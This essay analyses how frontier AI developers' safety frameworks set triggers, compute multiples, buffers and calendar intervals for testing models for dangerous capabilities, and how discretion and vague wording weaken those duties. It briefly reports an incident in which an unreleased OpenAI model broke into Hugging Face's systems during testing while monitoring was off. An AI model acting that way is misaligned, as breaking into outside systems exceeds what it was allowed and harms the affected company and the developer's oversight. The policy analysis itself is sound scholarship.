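# When and How AI Developers Must Assess Dangerous Capabilities: Discretion over Triggers, Scope and Effort

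## What triggers a capability assessment, and where discretion enters

A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer of highly capable AI models will look for dangerous abilities in them and what it will do if it finds any. The dangers are extreme, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon or one that could break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Developers usually promise to test only when a certain condition, called a trigger, is met. For example, training may have used far more computing power than before, six months may have passed, or a new model may be about to go on sale. The testing and analysis that follow make up a capability assessment. Usually, someone who works for the developer judges whether the trigger has occurred.

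### Where the frameworks came from, and which are in force

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The framework defined levels of dangerous capability, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and tied protective measures to each. Anthropic committed to testing for warning signs during training and to pausing if its models' capabilities were about to exceed its protections. It credited the general design to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes much the same scheme under the label "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025).

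The most important of those pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies initially signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish their own frameworks and to assess the risks of their models across the whole life of a model: before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The commitments are voluntary, and "as appropriate" lets each company choose when to assess its models during training. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

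Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026. The biggest change came with version 3.0 in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that general commitment and keeps a duty to delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals. It instead requires the company to publish a Risk Report, an overall account of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months.

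The latest full text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is version 2, from 15 April 2025, which the company is working to replace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company no longer thought the document fitted the systems it was building. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, its highest level of danger. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

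Both companies also keep separate documents for legal compliance, since laws in California, New York and the European Union now address some of the same subjects. When OpenAI released one of these documents, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it stressed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### The chain of duties

The duties are easiest to follow from start to finish in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. The trigger is any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. A model that meets this condition goes through automated tests, for which OpenAI has decided in advance what score counts as a warning. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can decide whether the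 model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower, more expensive work, such as trials with human experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, a further report must describe the safeguards and how well they work. The committee makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the High threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical threshold, the company needs safeguards even during development.

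A trigger leads to an assessment, the assessment to a finding against a capability threshold, and the finding to safeguards. Each duty depends on the one before, so if a model never meets the trigger, the developer doesn't have to test it or report to the committee, and nobody has to ask whether the existing safeguards are still enough. Developers often test anyway, but they have no obligation to and can stop.

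When a company does not assess a model, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it carefully considered the question and concluded that no assessment was due, or never considered it. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but its framework includes no promise to publish a decision that a model fell outside the rules.

An incident at OpenAI suggests what can go wrong at this first step. During testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had turned on monitoring for the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, as relayed by Constantin, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The parallel is loose, since monitoring is a safeguard and not a capability assessment. But a guess about a model's abilities, made before anyone has examined them closely, can likewise determine how thoroughly a developer assesses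 them.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a higher threshold under the old rules would have brought very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company a motive not to declare that it had reached one. Anthropic made this point about findings, but it seems to apply at least as well to triggers, because a company that avoids the assessment never has to face an awkward finding.

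### Five choices inside one clause

Most of the room for judgement sits in a few ordinary-looking words. Here is an invented clause, shorter than the real ones but built from the same parts:

> When measured capability (1) has doubled since the last assessed model (2), or six months of improvements have accumulated (3), the company will assess its frontier models (4) with appropriate effort (5).

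**(1) The measure.** Capability has no natural unit. The company could count computing power, average a set of test scores, or ask its researchers for an opinion, and a model's measured capability might double on one scale and barely change on another. Some frameworks have used a multiple of "effective compute", which expresses better performance as the amount of training computation that would have produced it. Anthropic's current policy sets no number here. It requires Anthropic to publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than the earlier ones.

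**(2) The baseline model.** Suppose three releases in a row are each 1.5 times as capable as the one before. If the company measures from the last model it *assessed*, the second release is 2.25 times as capable and must be tested. If it measures from the last model it *released*, the increase is always 1.5 times and it never has to test, even though the third release is more than three times as capable as any model it has assessed. Anthropic compares a new release with all the models whose risks it has analysed in a Risk Report, a system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) or another public document. The policy sets no minimum depth for that analysis, so a fairly thin one could raise the baseline for the next release.

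**(3) The start of the clock.** The company could count six months from the end of training, from the release, or from the day the last round of tests began or finished. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a model that it uses only internally and that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic *determines* that the model is of this kind, not when staff start using it.

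**(4) The objects covered.** The term "frontier models" may or may not include a smaller copy of a large model, an upgrade to an existing product, or a system that only employees can use. OpenAI's list includes every frontier model it plans to release externally. It includes incremental updates and distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. This is somewhat circular, because much of the assessment's purpose is to find out whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Anthropic's rule for internal models relies on a similar judgement, but its Risk Reports must at least cover any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

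**(5) The effort.** A company can test the right model at the right time and still learn little if the testers give the model poor tools or few attempts. In 2023 Anthropic set a figure for this effort, asking what a model could do after extra work worth up to 1% of its training cost. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with a general duty to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods go out of date.

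None of these choices is improper in itself. A clause that fixed all five would be long and would probably be obsolete within a year. But their effects compound, so a developer that took the convenient reading each time could comply with the clause's wording while doing a small fraction of the testing a reader would expect from it.

### Testing, deciding and publishing

A framework can give a company three separate duties when it assesses a model: to run the tests, to decide what the results mean, and to tell the public. The rules for each may differ, and a company can fulfill one while neglecting another.

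Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI's committee is supposed to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so it can find that a model has not crossed a threshold even when a score has triggered an alert, or the reverse. Two careful parties can also reach different conclusions from much the same evidence. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on AI systems automating AI research, and Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

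A few days later Anthropic made a decision without relying on a test of any existing model. On 9 November 2026, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met its threshold for automated research, though it called the assessment uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. That seems right, and the policy allows for it, since the threshold covers a doubling of the pace of progress that the company either observes or expects.

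The difference matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that the company concludes has crossed this same threshold. The policy does not settle whether a finding about future models makes any present model "highly capable", and questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee.

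Publication has its own scope and timing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied version 2, said the company would publish its findings with "each frontier model release", but the framework itself uses the narrower term "major deployments". Anthropic's regular Risk Reports can disclose information that a product launch would not. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), the August report discussed a then-unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Under a duty to publish only at release, that model would have remained undisclosed for as long as it stayed inside the company.

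### Discretion, breach, exception and vagueness

When a company tests less than people expected, critics tend to say that it broke its promise, and sometimes they are right. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out (Anthropic, 2026). It listed this among the cases where it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of its policy. This was a small breach, though the company added that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous. It then extended the interval to six months, so finishing several weeks after the three-month mark would no longer be a breach. It said that the extra days had allowed better testing and that it wanted to avoid rushed work.

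Using discretion is different from violating the text. Suppose OpenAI's staff expect a distilled model to be no more capable than its parent, and so run no assessment. If they are wrong, they have made a mistake, perhaps a serious one, but the problem lies in the drafting, which permits them to skip the assessment on that basis.

An express exception releases a company from a duty under conditions the company wrote down beforehand. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's early policies had a similar exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", and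 the second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. OpenAI's exception applies only to safeguards, so it does not permit the company to skip a test.

A vaguely worded threshold causes trouble after the company has done its testing. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a clear example. It depends on "dramatic acceleration", which the company defines as double the normal rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. To apply this definition, someone has to estimate what the ordinary rate would have been without AI's help and judge whether AI plausibly caused the difference. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Earlier triggers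 and harder testing would help only so far here, because people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model, or the company, had crossed the threshold.

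## Effective compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and a developer knows it before running any tests. More compute usually makes a model more capable, so a rise in compute is a convenient signal that it is time to test again. But developers also keep finding better data and better training methods. If a company learned to get twice as much out of each operation, a rule based only on the number of operations would not reflect the improvement. Effective compute is meant to account for such improvements by measuring how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same performance.

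### From a loss curve to a multiple

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic used "effective compute" to mean approximately how much computation a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. The company planned to measure it by tracking how a model's capabilities scale, for example using cross-entropy loss on a test set. This loss scores how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

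By May 2025 Anthropic had defined effective compute more exactly. A K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text.) Anthropic planned to measure this during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another metric "in a similar spirit".

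The newer wording is better targeted at dangerous capabilities, because a model can get better at predicting ordinary text without getting much better at biology. It is also narrower, because the 2025 definition covers only the pretrained model, while the 2023 definition also counted improvements in fine-tuning, at least on paper.

In symbols, suppose the baseline model used compute C₀, and let P(C) be the performance that the baseline's training recipe would reach with compute C. If the new model's performance is P_new, its effective compute increase is the number K that solves:

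P_new = P(K × C₀)

To get a number out of this, the company needs a curve for P. Researchers often find that loss falls as a power of compute:

L(C) = a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that the company fits to models it has already trained. If the baseline model has loss L₀ and the new model has loss L₁, the constant a cancels and the increase is:

K = (L₀ / L₁)^(1/b)

Suppose an invented baseline model has a loss of 2.00 and an exponent b of 0.05. Doubling the compute would lower the loss to about 1.93, quadrupling it to 1.87, and multiplying it by six to 1.83. If the company then trains a new model and measures a loss of 1.87, the increase in effective compute is 4x, whether the company used four times the compute, used twice as much with methods that were twice as efficient, or used the same amount with much better data.

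In this example, the loss changed by less than 7% between 1x and 4x effective compute. Because the formula raises a ratio of losses to the power of 20, a small change in the measured loss becomes a large change in the effective compute multiple.

### The 4x interval and the 6x buffer

In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It intended the tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the capabilities it was concerned about, and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute.

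The 4x testing interval and the sixfold safety margin are meant to catch a model before it becomes dangerous. If the dangerous level of effective compute is D, the alarm goes off at D/6. In the worst case, a model tests just below D/6 and the company keeps training. The next test is due when effective compute has grown by another 4x, which puts the model at about two thirds of D. The alarm then goes off, and the company pauses unless the stronger safeguards are already in place. If all goes to plan, the company never trains a model that is more dangerous than it can handle.

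The worst case leaves a margin of 6/4, or 1.5x, for error. If the testers got less out of the model than a determined attacker would, the model is closer to D than it looks, and a better way of prompting it, if found later, would move it closer still. An error of 2x would put the model at 8/6 of the dangerous level, a third beyond it, when the alarm first goes off. On the invented loss curve above, 1.5x corresponds to a difference of about 2% in loss.

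Training may also continue while the tests run, which was one of the buffer's stated purposes. Suppose a new run uses as much compute every ten days as the last tested model used in total, with no change in methods. It reaches 4x on day 40 and 6x on day 60. If the earlier model was just below the alarm, the testers have twenty days to finish before the new one reaches the dangerous level, assuming they have made no other mistake.

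Anthropic had a plan in case a model had already passed the next safety level during training. The company would immediately lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether the danger was severe enough to delete them. If the company found that a test had been too cautious and the real buffer was more than 6x, it could write new tests, update the policy and carry on. That is reasonable, since a false alarm shouldn't stop a company forever, but it required someone to estimate the true size of the buffer when a large estimate was most convenient.

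Estimating that size is hard. To know that an alarm sits 6x below a danger, the company has to know how a skill such as planning a biological attack grows with effective compute in models that nobody has trained yet. A loss curve is enough to set the interval but not the buffer, because a particular skill may jump even while loss falls smoothly.

### Which model to measure from

A 4x trigger depends on its baseline model, as the doubling in the invented clause did. Suppose a company has fully assessed one model and then releases a series of others, each with 1.8x the effective compute of the last.

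| Release | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Compared with the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| Second | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| Third | 5.8x | 1.8x |
| Tenth, if no full assessment intervenes | 357x | 1.8x |

If the company measures growth in effective compute from the last fully assessed model, a test comes due at the third release. If it measures from the previous release instead, a test never comes due, even once the company is selling a model with more than 350 times the effective compute of any model it has fully assessed.

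Even with the stricter baseline, the company can't test at exactly 4x if it tests only finished models, because its models go straight from 3.2x to 5.8x. With a 6x buffer and a starting model just under the alarm, the third release would be at 97% of the dangerous level before anyone tested it. Testing during training, as Anthropic promised in 2023, solves this because the company would pause the third model's training run to test it at 4x.

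Anthropic's 2023 policy did not specify the baseline model for the "4x jump". The natural reading is 4x since the last evaluation, and the buffer's arithmetic only works on that reading. Anthropic's later policy specified the baseline as the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. This was an improvement because successive small increases in effective compute now counted together toward the trigger.

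The same policy also used effective compute, with a different baseline, to decide when training had to pause. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had yet built, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. A pretraining run that reached that level had to pause until the security was ready. An error in measuring effective compute would therefore affect whether training could continue, as well as when the next test was due.

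### What the developer still has to choose

**Task weights.** Suppose a new model's coding has improved as much as it would have with 9x the compute, and its science as much as it would have with 2x. If the company weights the two equally and averages on a logarithmic scale, the overall increase is 4.2x and a test is due. If science gets three quarters of the weight, the increase is 2.9x and no test is due. Either choice is defensible. A company worried mainly about biological weapons might want science to count for more, but it would then skip the test despite a large gain in coding, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks. Anthropic named coding and science as examples of what it would include, but did not give the weights in the definition.

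A simple fix would be to drop the average and test whenever any one dangerous domain passes the multiple. This would trigger more tests, some of them unnecessary, but a weak result in one domain could no longer cancel out a strong result in another.

**The fitted curve.** If the new model has a loss of 1.88 and the baseline model has a loss of 2.00, effective compute has increased 3.4x with an exponent of 0.05, or 4.7x with an exponent of 0.04. Whether the company owes a test therefore depends on a difference of 0.01 in a constant that its own staff estimated. The problem gets worse as methods change, because the curve must describe how the *old* recipe would have performed with more compute. Nobody is likely to pay for a large training run of an outdated model to check this, so the company extends the curve from smaller runs.

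Measurements taken during a training run add another difficulty. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a partly trained model may look weaker than it is because it has not yet had its later fine-tuning, and that performance may not rise steadily with compute partway through training. It promised to fine-tune models for its mid-training tests and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining inaccuracy.

After pretraining, developers improve a model with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), better prompts, and software that lets it use tools. Anthropic's 2025 definition excluded these post-training improvements from the compute measure. The company had no metric for their effect, so it counted them in calendar time, with a full assessment due after six months' worth had built up. It described combining compute and post-training progress in one number as ongoing research.

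The omitted post-training gains can be very large. For example, a model's pretraining might be worth 2x and its post-training another 5x. If the gains multiply, the model performs like a baseline model with ten times the compute, but the official measure counts only the 2x. Unless the six months are up, only the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion could then require a full assessment under the policy.

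OpenAI's account of its own progress suggests that gains outside pretraining had become central by 2025. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it said that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", and that it was releasing better models more often as a result. It did not give a multiple for the effect, so its account doesn't show whether 5x is realistic.

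The most useful source of numbers is an older survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which Anthropic's 2025 policy links to when it describes these techniques. Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x on the relevant benchmark, and some to increasing it by more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

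A gain of 5x is more than three times the 1.5x margin in the 2023 design, and a gain of 20x exceeds the entire buffer. However, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, a technique worth 20x on one benchmark may do little on another, and two techniques that each give 5x will not necessarily give 25x together. The survey also predates the reasoning models that OpenAI was describing. More importantly, the buffer never had to absorb every post-training gain. If testers already use the best prompts and tools they know of, the test results include those gains. Only techniques that the testers fail to use, or that someone invents after the test, use up the margin. The survey therefore doesn't show that the 2023 scheme would have failed, but it does show that a single new technique introduced between two tests could have been enough to make it fail.

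**Computation at the time of use.** A model can often do better if it has longer to work on a problem, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. This takes computation during use but doesn't add to the model's training compute. The companies didn't explain how to treat this computation in any of the definitions they published between 2023 and 2025.

Inference compute is awkward to add to effective compute, because the performance of a model that can think for a minute or a day depends on the time limit someone chooses. If the company gives the old and new models the same short limit, it may see little difference between them, even though the new one would perform far better if both had a day. The company could measure at several limits and use the largest gap, but that method is quite different from the original idea, which was based on the loss curve.

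Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly addresses the issue by committing the company to trying to apply appropriate "inference compute", meaning computation at the time of use, when testing for dangerous capabilities. This should make the tests more realistic, but it doesn't affect how much progress has to accumulate before they take place.

### Three companies and their multiples

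Anthropic was the first large developer to publish an interval, and two others followed with different numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, set the smallest interval. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, including for any effective compute increase of more than 2x or any "major algorithmic breakthrough".

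On its face, this was the strictest of the three rules. The 2x increase was only an example of when testing was due, so a smaller increase could also call for it, and the mention of breakthroughs covered progress that a compute measure might miss. But OpenAI did not define effective compute where it used the term, name a baseline model, or say what made a breakthrough "major". A company that compared each release with the previous one could have stayed under 2x indefinitely by taking the 1.8x steps in the example above.

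Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had the largest multiple and the weakest wording. The company was "aiming" to evaluate its models for every 6x increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework did define effective compute, as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. It added that a 6x increase would correspond to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure fits a developer that enlarges the model and its training data in proportion, because compute then grows with the square of the model's size, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

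Google DeepMind's scheme differs most from Anthropic's in its buffer. The company planned to design warning tests that it was confident a model would set off before coming within 6x of a dangerous level. The critical post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* describes this as a buffer of "at least 6x". The interval between tests was also 6x. In the worst case, a model that just missed setting off the warning tests would grow by 6x before the next test and reach the dangerous level. Unless the tests were more cautious than the text required, this left no margin, whereas Anthropic's scheme left a thin one of 1.5x.

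| Framework | Interval | Buffer | Position at the next test, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | No multiple given | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 6x | 67% of the dangerous level |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x (an aim) | 6x | 100% of the dangerous level |

How often each multiple would have called for a test depends on the pace of progress. In the year of ninefold growth that Anthropic uses to illustrate its threshold for automated research, effective compute doubles in a little under four months, quadruples in seven and a half, and grows sixfold in almost ten. If progress sped up to 81-fold a year, these times would halve. An advantage of a compute trigger over a calendar is that tests automatically come sooner when progress speeds up. In 2023 Anthropic was already considering an interval of 2x for more dangerous models.

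### How the numbers left the frameworks

None of these multiples is still in force as a trigger for testing. They went one at a time, mostly without much explanation.

Anthropic removed its buffer first, in October 2024. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support "confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require, though it still aspired to have one. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results. This was honest and probably right, given how hard the 6x figure was to verify. But Anthropic kept the 4x interval between tests, which without a known buffer no longer guaranteed an alarm before a model became dangerous. If the real gap between the alarm and the danger was 3x, a model could cross it between two tests.

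Anthropic kept some protection against this. Its full assessment had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising improvements in post-training techniques. According to the 2025 text, it also let the Responsible Scaling Officer set a limit below 4x on further training when a model was only barely under a threshold, which left a previously fixed margin to one person's judgement.

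Google DeepMind dropped its multiple in February 2025. In the main text of version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced "every 6x" with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. It still referred to a safety buffer, and said it might test more often if the rate of progress made the buffer inadequate, but it no longer gave the buffer's size. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), announcing the new version, lists changes to security, safeguards and the handling of models that might deceive people, but doesn't mention the 6x interval or explain why it was removed.

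OpenAI followed two months later. In version 2 of its framework, the rules on testing scope are based on planned deployments and include no effective compute multiple. OpenAI also narrowed its broad promise to test before, during and after training. It now selects a version of a model to assess during development if its forecasts and threat models justify it. OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite do not mention the 2x rule, but they suggest an argument against it. If reasoning methods can produce new capabilities with less training, a trigger based on training compute will go off too late. OpenAI responded with automated tests that it could run as releases became more frequent. In its separate legal compliance document, OpenAI also promises such tests before deployment and sets no effective compute multiple.

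Anthropic kept its 4x effective compute trigger until February 2026. The table of contents in version 3.0 of its policy no longer has a section on capability assessment, and the current text has no compute trigger for tests. Evaluations now feed into the regular Risk Reports. The current policy's changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no specific reason for dropping the 4x trigger.

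The public argument was about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relayed an executive's comment to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a much stronger reason to drop a promise to pause than a promise to test, because testing takes staff time and perhaps causes some delay but doesn't by itself stop a company from training anything. The argument bears on testing only indirectly. Under the old policy, a bad test result could lead to a pause, so a company that no longer wanted to commit to pausing had less need for a strict testing schedule.

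Anthropic's current policy does contain a more general defence, which is that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers to ask for a strong argument and leave the method open. Anthropic admits the drawback that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the change, anticipated that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some readers, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

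A company could have kept the effective-compute multiple as a minimum trigger and added others for post-training. The best case for removing the multiples is that they mainly tracked pretraining while more and more of the progress came from elsewhere, and that they looked more precise than they were, since a small change to a fitted curve could shift them. Both points seem true, but they are reasons to measure more. If pretraining alone has brought a model to 4x, the model has almost certainly changed enough to deserve a test, even if the multiple leaves out some of the gains.

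Google DeepMind's current rules partly adopt the broader measurement. After a post-training run, the company checks whether the new version has improved meaningfully on the last fully assessed version. This catches improvements that a pretraining curve would miss, and small gains add up across versions because the baseline stays fixed until the next full assessment. However, the company decides what counts as meaningful, and the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

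Outsiders could not have checked the old triggers either, since the clauses that set them did not require any company to publish its effective compute measurements. But employees could have checked them, and Anthropic's earlier policy already gave staff a way to report suspected violations anonymously. An employee who saw a model pass the 4x threshold without a full assessment would have had a definite fact to report, whereas a failure to test "regularly" is much harder to report.

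## Calendar intervals and when the clock starts

A calendar interval is a crude way to account for the post-training gains that a compute measure misses. Using one means assuming that these gains build up at a fairly steady rate, so that after a set number of months the old test results no longer describe what the model can do.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, promised an evaluation every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements", as well as after every 4x increase in effective compute. By May 2024, when it published the post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company was retesting its most capable model every three months. One reader asked what would happen if three months passed during a training run before effective compute had grown 4x, and thought that both the policy and the post left this unclear.

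### How much can change in three months

Anthropic's staff made a rough guess at this for Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, by estimating what another three months of work on prompting and fine-tuning would do without further pretraining. According to a commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, they gave a 30% chance that the model would set off the alarm for autonomous replication (the ability to acquire resources and copy itself), a 30% chance that it would set off at least one alarm for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance for cyberattacks.

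These alarms were set to go off below the dangerous level, and an Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates warned readers not to put too much confidence in the 30%, partly because nobody knew yet which tests the company would use in the next round. The employee expected the company to test early if it found a technique likely to set off an alarm. Still, a 30% chance of an alarm within three months is a good reason to test again after three months. If the following three months carried the same risk, the chance of an alarm within six months would be about half.

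Another estimate comes from a footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces. The company put the average growth in effective compute between 2018 and 2024 at about 35x a year. It attributed 4.2x to larger training runs, 2.8x to better algorithms and 3x to post-training. If post-training gains compound evenly at 3x a year, the gain after m months is:

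3^(m/12)

That is 1.3x after three months and 1.7x after six. The 2023 scheme left a margin of 1.5x in the worst case, which would cover three months of post-training gains but not six. However, Anthropic called the 3x figure an informal estimate, and Stein-Perlman suspected it was too high.

### Why three months became six

Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six in October 2024, explaining that the shorter schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

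This is plausible. The new policy allowed about a month for a round of testing and the decision that followed. Testers would spend about a third of their time on formal rounds if they tested every three months, but only about a sixth if they tested every six months. They could use the time saved to build harder tests, which Anthropic needed as its models improved.

But Anthropic could have solved the problem in other ways, such as hiring more testers, or running a short automated round every three months and doing the slow, expensive work every six. In 2023 it had also expected to test more often as models became more dangerous. The longer interval might still have been the better choice, since careful testing twice a year can be better than careless testing four times a year, but the only public evidence for this trade-off is Anthropic's own account.

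Part of that account is the round that Anthropic finished three days late, a delay that the company said posed minimal risk. (Some tests still lacked basic elicitation techniques, which fits the complaint about rushed work.)

Finishing three days late in a ninety-day interval hardly matters for safety, but it illustrates how a finishing deadline affects testers. They have to guess how long a round will take and start early enough. If they discover in the last week that a test is faulty, they can either fix it and miss the deadline or use it as it is. Anthropic's teams chose to be late, and most people who care about the results would probably want them to.

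### Intervals at other companies

Two other companies set compute multiples, but only Google DeepMind also named a number of months. It counted three months of fine-tuning progress, which isn't quite the same as three calendar months. If staff leave a model alone from January to March, arguably no progress has occurred. Anthropic's phrase "six months' worth" had the same ambiguity until the company specified calendar time.

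Google DeepMind currently checks after each post-training run, which is in some ways better than checking at calendar intervals because it ties the checks to development work. But like OpenAI's deployment trigger, this approach does not depend on how much time has passed.

The difference matters when a company stops changing a model. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and does no post-training or new deployment for a year, while its customers find much better ways to prompt it and connect it to tools. Neither Google DeepMind's check nor OpenAI's trigger would apply. A calendar interval would still require an assessment if it covered existing models, as Anthropic's did in 2024.

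| Company | Calendar interval at first | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three months (2023) | Six months (2024), then a report every three to six months (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim (2024) | "Regularly" (2025), with a check after post-training runs |
| OpenAI | None; "as often as needed" (2023) | None; new or updated deployments (2025) |

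### "Routinely", "ideally" and "about a month"

Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a six-month figure, but the wording around it was loose. The company said it would "routinely" test its models, beginning with a preliminary check of whether a full assessment was due, and would run these checks on new and existing models "as needed". Once a model met the condition for a full assessment, the company should "ideally" finish testing and reach a decision within "about a month".

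Stein-Perlman objected to "routinely" as soon as the policy came out. If Anthropic learns that six months have passed only when it checks, the real interval depends on how often it checks, and the policy didn't say how often that would be. He wanted a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

A member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, who had worked on the update, replied that this made no sense, because by Stein-Perlman's own description the policy already required what he was asking for, a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman answered that the company could follow the policy and still wait longer than six months. If "routinely" means every two months, the company could check 5.5 months after the last full assessment, find that nothing is due, and not begin the next assessment until it checks again at 7.5 months.

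Another commenter pointed out that the old policy seemed to require a round to *finish* within three months of the last one, which is awkward when nobody knows how long testing will take. The commenter had understood the new policy as setting the date when a round must *start*, and thought that was reasonable, but it meant Anthropic couldn't quite say that it would do a full assessment every six months.

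The choice of reading makes a large difference to how old the results can get. Counting from the end of the previous round, and assuming that a round takes one month:

| How the company applies the rule | Longest gap between finished rounds |
|---|---|
| 2023: finish within three months | 3 months |
| 2024: finish within six months | 6 months |
| 2024: start at six months | 7 months |
| 2024: check at 5.5 and 7.5 months, then start | 8.5 months |

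The interval could exceed 8.5 months, because the word "ideally" allows a round to overrun. At Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year, post-training alone would add about 2.2x over 8.5 months, compared with 1.3x over the original three.

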